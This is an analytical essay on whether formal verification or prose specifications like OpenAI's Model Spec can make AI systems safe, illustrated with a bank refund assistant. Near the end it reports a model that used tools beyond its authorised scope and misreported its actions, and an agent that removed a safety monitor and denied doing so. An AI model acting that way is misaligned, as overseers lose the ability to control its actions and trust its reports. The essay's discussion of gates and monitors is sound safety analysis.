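Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that such failures follow from what a proof is. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm at the American missile-warning station in Thule, Greenland. On 5 October 1960, the station reported a large Soviet attack. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers hadn't predicted.

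Smith uses "model" for a simplified picture of the world, not in the logician's sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers act on representations, and people write those representations in terms of a model.
2. Every model is partial. It has to ignore most of the world to be of any use.
3. Actions aren't partial. A computer that injects a drug injects it into a real patient, including everything about the patient that the model left out.
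4. People write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.
5. The proof therefore relates two descriptions to each other, and leaves open whether the model fits the world.

Smith concludes that computer scientists should call such results proofs of "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". A proof that the Thule software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the specification left out the moon.

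Two other examples show how hard it is to write a good specification. One program must find numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but isn't what anybody wanted. The programmer rules out 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Similarly, a contract for a refrigerator can specify temperature, power and volume, but nobody thinks to add that the refrigerator mustn't hurl objects across the room when the door opens, or that a customer mustn't put a toaster inside and then complain about the temperature.

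The factoring example shows a different gap. Numbers have no hidden features that the model leaves out, so programmers can fix the specification by stating what they wanted. At Thule, the designers knew they wanted to detect missiles, but their model of the sky was wrong. The bank has both problems. Its points scheme resembles Thule because the model lacks a distinction that matters. In Eli's case, the bank doesn't yet know what it wants, which is worse than failing to write it down.

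The weakest part of the argument is Smith's claim that we have no theory of how models relate to the world. The bank can investigate that relation without such a theory. It could contact a random sample of verified customers through their branches and find out how many had passed the check themselves. The result would be an estimate with a margin of error, not a proof, so premise 5 still holds. Smith accepts such evidence, and says that people usually trust programs because they have worked reliably in use. He adds that simulations cannot replace this evidence, because programmers build them from the same model.

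Smith's argument has held up better than some of its details. When Smith wrote, researchers could verify programs of only several hundred lines. They can now verify far larger ones, but none of the five premises depends on a program's size. In a later column, which egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

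People also reason from partial models, and Smith thought a few seconds was too little time for either a person or a machine to decide whether to launch missiles. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should make the decisions instead of machines.

### Facts that the bank creates

The argument has less force where institutions fix the categories. Smith allows for this, borrowing Terry Winograd's term "systematic domains" for areas with clearly predefined objects and relations, such as warehouse inventories. The argument is weaker still for bank accounts. Unlike a box in a warehouse, which exists whether or not the inventory lists it, an account is a savings account because the bank and the customer agreed to treat it as one. When the bank's official register lists it under SavingsAccount, the entry helps make that classification true, so the model has little room to differ from the world.

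Hart explains that rules work well in such areas because it matters much more that everybody follows the same procedure than which procedure they follow. Examples are which side of the road people drive on and which formalities they must complete to transfer land. Few circumstances could outweigh the need for a common procedure, and lawmakers can list most of them. The limit of 100 euros is similar because no fact about refunds makes 100 the right number. The axiom therefore can't be wrong about the limit, although it can be out of date.

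An official entry can still be wrong, however. Hart compares a court to a scorer whom the players have appointed to give final rulings. For the purposes of the game, the score is whatever the scorer says, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong, for example by recording a run when the batsman never moved. Similarly, if an employee freezes the wrong account, it really is frozen, and the assistant is right to refuse payments into it. The employee has still made a mistake, and no axiom about frozen accounts will reveal it.

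The bank's terms therefore differ in how far its own records can settle them:

| Term | What makes it true | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SavingsAccount | the agreement and the bank's register | the register may not match the agreement |
| FrozenAccount | an authorised employee's entry | the employee may have had no grounds |
| VerifiedCustomer | passing the identity check | a thief may have passed it |
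| InvestmentAdvice | the content of the message, as the law defines advice | the bank's label may not match the law |
| Fraudulent charge | what happened at the shop | the customer's report may be false |

The bank could try to move terms up this table by redefining them. If "verified customer" means only somebody who has passed the check, a correct record of the check settles whether someone is one. Eli is then a verified customer, and so is the thief who took over Ana's phone number. The axiom can no longer be false, but it doesn't protect Ana, because the bank wanted to pay only genuine customers and the definition can't settle whether people who pass the check are genuine. Hart describes a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is what the scorer says, so the scorer can never make a mistake but the score no longer measures how well anybody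 played.

Redefinition doesn't work at all for investment advice, because the bank doesn't decide what counts as advice. If a regulator or a court finds that message 3 was advice, it makes no difference that the ontology classified it as an explanation. The bank could instead restrict the assistant to fixed messages that its lawyers have approved one by one. The bank does control what counts as an "approved message", and a gate can check for one by comparing text. But the assistant could then no longer explain interest rates in its own words.

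## Formal scope or trained judgement: the dispute in AI safety

A bank that lets its assistant explain interest rates in its own words has to trust the language model's judgement. AI safety researchers disagree about how far to trust such judgement. Some want developers to prove that a system will stay within stated limits. OpenAI and other developers instead describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose and train their models to follow that description.

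### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee needs a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. An ontology could supply part of each:

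| Component | What an ontology could supply | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| World model | names for refunds, accounts and customers, and facts about them that always hold | how the world changes, how likely each outcome is, and how it affects people |
| Safety specification | the definition of PermittedAction | limits on outcomes and on their probabilities |
| Verifier | a reasoner that checks a proposed action | a proof that covers everything the assistant might do |

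Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It can check the bank's limit of 100 euros, because a program can read the amount in the payment request. But a rule that no refund may leave a customer worse off also depends on the refund's effects. If Ana's 80 euros were the premium for her travel insurance, refunding them might cancel her cover a week before a trip, and the refund would still be a permitted action. An ontologist could describe the cancellation as an effect of the payment, but could not state in description logic how likely Ana is to need the cover.

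No world model is perfect, so Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors using probabilities. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the bank's identity check wrongly passes an impostor in at most one refund in 1,000. The chance that 100 refunds all go to genuine customers is then at least 90%, but for 1,000 refunds the bound falls to 37%. The error rate itself has to be measured, because it cannot be derived by proof.

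Human behaviour is very hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier would then have to show that the system is safe under all of them. Entailment also has to cover every possibility. The bank can't predict whether Fay will lend her card to a carer, but it can ask for a proof that covers both cases.

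They also rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Prose that an AI system interprets is at level 2. Hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the bank's, are at level 3. At level 4, a formula can contain a concept that a neural network recognises, so the bank could write a logical rule about InvestmentAdvice and train a network to decide which messages count as that. The ranking is by how much safety each approach would give if it worked, so three axioms about refunds aren't necessarily more useful than a long prose document.

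The argument for formal specification is that testing can miss serious failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade.

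### Dickson's case against guarantees

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replies that the methods structural engineers use give estimates of how likely a bridge is to fail, and advocates of guaranteed safety want much more than that. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. (Smith had argued in 1985 that a proof relates only two descriptions to each other.)

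Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

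The threats that most worry safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, a program would have to simulate a whole body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The program would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Google's researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a brain.

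Misinformation may be harder still, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. The developer of a world model wouldn't know whose beliefs to include.

Advocates of proof want guarantees because tests are unreliable against clever adversaries and in new situations, but a guarantee depends on an accurate world model, which is hardest to build in those same conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is weak, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose one that doesn't depend on the details,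 whereas a verifier has to cover every plan. The attacker's knowledge may also be in a form nobody can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accurate models of people may be hard to interpret.

A better answer is to prove something narrower. According to one published reply to Dickson, he attacks an impossible version of the proposal, in which a verifier predicts everything a piece of DNA could do. The narrower aim is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. That is realistic, but the synthesiser could still make a pathogen missing from the list. The bank's payment limit is also realistic to prove, but it does not prevent harms outside what it specifies.

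Dickson also undervalues estimates. A 1% chance that a machine will produce a deadly virus is unacceptable. But the bank can accept an identity check that lets 1% of refunds go to impostors if every refund is guaranteed not to exceed 100 euros, because the average loss is then at most one euro per refund.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent improve a predictive model as it acts, while building a symbolic summary of that model for a verifier to analyse. The learned model would supply the changes and probabilities that an ontology lacks. A bank's system, for example, might learn from past cases how often customers who pass the identity check later report fraud, though a thief with a new method could suddenly make the learned figures wrong.

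### Where the UK programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of research with a £59 million programme. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is its director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical domains.

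The plan has changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team for specialised machine-learning research because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon without its help. It then dropped a planned funding round for applications that combine software with physical equipment, as its *Safeguarded AI* page explains. Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on cybersecurity and on tools that let groups of AI agents produce formally verified work. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices.

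Dickson thinks formal verification works in this area, because programs and chip designs are already systems of symbols. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, and still names energy grids and clinical trials among the areas where it might demonstrate the tools, so the change should not be read as a concession. For now, though, the money is going mainly to proofs about code, which will do more to help a bank trust its payment software than to help it trust its definition of a genuine customer.

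### Describing behaviour in prose

OpenAI explained in March 2026 why it doesn't reduce its Model Spec to a few goals or to a mechanical rulebook. A model told only to be "helpful and safe" would have to decide for itself which content to refuse, and people would have no text to argue about. But detailed rules can't anticipate every case. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution together with the rulings that interpret it. The Spec has a small set of hard rules that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

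The October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec moved further towards judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version puts faithfulness to human intent first, followed by harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI retired most of the detailed guidance on style, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer.

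Rules are easiest to give up in matters of style, because a reply in the wrong tone rarely does much damage. The limits elsewhere mostly survived. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged, the order of authority much the same, and several new pages on how to use context. One change loosened a rule by moving guidance on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, though Mowshowitz reports an assessment by the AI model Opus that this made no practical difference.

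OpenAI also limits what counts as good judgement. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against models that follow instructions only literally and models that privately decide what somebody "really" wants. If Ana asks for the refund that would cancel her insurance, the assistant should mention the cancellation and then let her choose, even though no axiom in the bank's ontology would prompt it to mention this.

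Prose also makes it easier to exclude off-topic requests. The bank's reasoner couldn't exclude a taxi booking without an extra axiom, but a language model needs only the sentence "You help customers with refunds." In an example from the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes an assistant for a recipe app whose user asks for sports news. The developer's instructions don't mention sport, but the assistant should recognise that the request is off-topic and offer a recipe instead.

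Other developers strike a different balance between rules and judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

### What an auditor can check against prose

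An auditor can read a public prose specification, find the version in force on a given day and compare it with what a model did. This works well in clear cases. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test in which a developer tells a chatbot to reply with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three. An auditor doesn't need a theory of values to see that a reply with three haiku breaks the rule.

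The full test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Spec. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance. A reply passes if its median score is at least 6. OpenAI's models passed on between 72% and 89% of the prompts.

Guo and Wolfe say that in theory the Spec should be enough for the grader, but that adding the notes made the grading more accurate. People had to settle in advance how the Spec applied to each prompt, much as a court settles how a statute applies. GPT-5 Thinking, which did the grading, also received the highest score. It may have behaved best, or it may have favoured replies that matched its own reading of the Spec, although the researchers reduced this risk by checking the notes against replies that people had labelled.

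The test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so it can easily miss a fault. A model that breaks a rule in one conversation in ten will still pass three independent prompts about that rule 73% of the time. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge this limit, and also that they used everyday requests instead of attempts to trick the model. Their prompts also leave out agentic settings, in which a model acts through other software, so they don't test whether an assistant would issue a forbidden refund. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* makes a similar criticism of the tests on a later OpenAI model, arguing that good results on mundane tests can't support general claims about alignment.

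More prompts would reduce the uncertainty but leave some questions unanswered. An auditor can't run a program that proves two paragraphs of English never conflict. OpenAI tries to find such conflicts by hand, such as the one between being warm and not telling white lies. An auditor also can't tell from a correct reply why the model gave it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

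When two careful readers disagree about whether a reply showed "care", there may be no fact for the auditor to find. Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new Spec for adding many examples with obvious answers, which give little help with difficult cases. An ontology would settle disagreements about "care" by fixing a definition, but the bank's trouble with investment advice suggests that the definition would often be wrong.

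### The model that went beyond its task

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help but less honest about which actions it had taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

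A lack of written rules probably wasn't the cause. The Spec of October 2025 already required a model to keep strictly to an agreed scope, even if going outside it seemed to help the user, and to ask before widening it. The case also counts against the expectation that good judgement comes with greater ability, since this model was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable about permission. It is only one model, though, and OpenAI's testing did catch the problem.

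Software outside the model could have prevented some of this behaviour. If a gate accepts calls only to listed tools, the model can't use an unlisted one. The gate's log would also give an auditor a record of actions that doesn't depend on the model's own reports. But a gate helps less with the failure to ask permission. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder, and it deletes a draft with the same tool it needs for deleting duplicates. Whether it should have asked first depends on how much the draft mattered.

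The gate must also be somewhere the model can't change it. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Does AI make formalisation cheap?

Machine-checked proofs, such as those for Ileri and colleagues' verified reasoner, used to take people a great deal of work. AI can now do much of that work. As early as 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in Lean.

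A mathematician can rely on such a proof without following it line by line, provided they trust Lean's checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The problems came from the Olympiad, and people translated them into Lean before AlphaProof started work.

A bank that wants a proof that its assistant pays only genuine customers has the opposite problem. Once the bank has defined "genuine customer", a reasoner may prove this in less than a second, but the bank doesn't know whether the definition should include Eli, the carer with Fay's card. A checked proof shows only that the theorem follows from the definition, even if the definition is one the bank would regret.

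*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of verification, describes a program that analyses a neural network trained to add numbers, extracts the method the network learned as Python code, and proves that the code adds any numbers correctly. The talk presents this as a toy example and expresses the hope that the approach will extend to many other algorithms. Addition is a convenient case because everyone agrees on the right answer. A task such as "explain interest rates without giving advice" has no comparable standard against which to prove the extracted code.

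Making proofs easier to produce would still help the bank. An AI system could extend a verified reasoner to handle "at most 100", or prove that the payment software enforces the limit. It could also draft axioms, as the model in the Siemens study did, and invent awkward cases for the staff to judge. Judging them would still be slow. If a model produces 1,000 cases and an employee spends two minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours, and the hardest cases will need a meeting with the lawyers.

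The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes AI-written software with proofs but denies that it can replace work on making AI systems themselves safe. The speaker argues that a company selling only verified tools in place of generally capable AI would lose to competitors. This is a fair objection to replacing a general assistant with a formal one, but it does not apply to putting a verified gate between the assistant and the bank's money.

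### Dividing the work

The bank could write formal rules for the limits it can list and leave the rest to the model. OpenAI's 2025 Spec contains a sketch of such an arrangement. It recommends recording an agreed scope in a partly structured form, so that the platform can check, enforce and audit it. For the bank, the record might be:

```
allowed_tools         check_identity, issue_refund
max_cost              100 euros
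latest_time           18:00
tool_constraints      issue_refund only for a verified customer
additional_details    "Be patient with customers who seem confused."
```

Ordinary software can enforce the first three lines. An ontology could help with the fourth, because "verified customer" may depend on several kinds of account, customer and representative. Only the model or an employee can follow the fifth. The second line must specify whether 100 euros is the limit for one refund or for the whole conversation, because under the first reading the assistant could pay Ana 250 euros in three parts. If the assistant can delegate work to other agents, the gate must count their payments too.

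The model should be able to decline a refund that the gate would allow, for instance because Fay sounds frightened and somebody seems to be telling her what to type, but it should not be able to release one that the gate blocks. Then, as long as the gate gets its facts from the bank's own records, no failure of the model's judgement can produce a single refund above the limit. In a loosely similar way, chip designers often prove that smaller parts are correct and test the whole design by simulation.

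Advocates of proof can object that this protects the bank where it was already fairly safe. The assistant could do far more harm by persuading Ana to move 5,000 euros herself, and payment limits don't restrict what the assistant says. The bank could block messages that a neural network classifies as advice, as in a level 4 specification. But the guarantee would then be only as good as the network, and a customer who wanted advice could keep rephrasing the question until a message got through. For this part of the assistant's work, the bank has no proof and must rely on testing, monitoring and employees.

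People who favour judgement can object that a fixed limit will sometimes block the right action. Suppose the bank has wrongly charged Ana 110 euros, and she is abroad with no other money. A sensible employee would refund her at once, but the gate will block the refund, so the assistant must pass her to an employee, who may not be available until morning. If the bank responds by requiring human approval in more and more cases, people who have to confirm trivial actions will get used to confirming everything, a danger OpenAI mentions in the 2025 Spec.

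OpenAI adds that some of its explicit rules exist only because earlier models weren't intelligent enough to work out the right behaviour, and that models need such help less over time. This is a good reason to drop instructions about how to lay out a calculation, but not to drop the refund limit, which the bank set to cap its losses if a model makes a mistake or a thief deceives it. A more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes, but it still can't see whether Ana or a thief is holding her phone.

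The bank can use disagreements between the gate and the model to adjust the boundary. Whenever the gate blocks a refund that the model would have paid, an employee could decide the case without seeing the model's recommendation. If employees approve nearly all refunds between 100 and 150 euros, and later checks find little fraud among them, the limit is probably too low. If employees often reject these refunds, the bank has learned how much it was relying on the gate to stop them.
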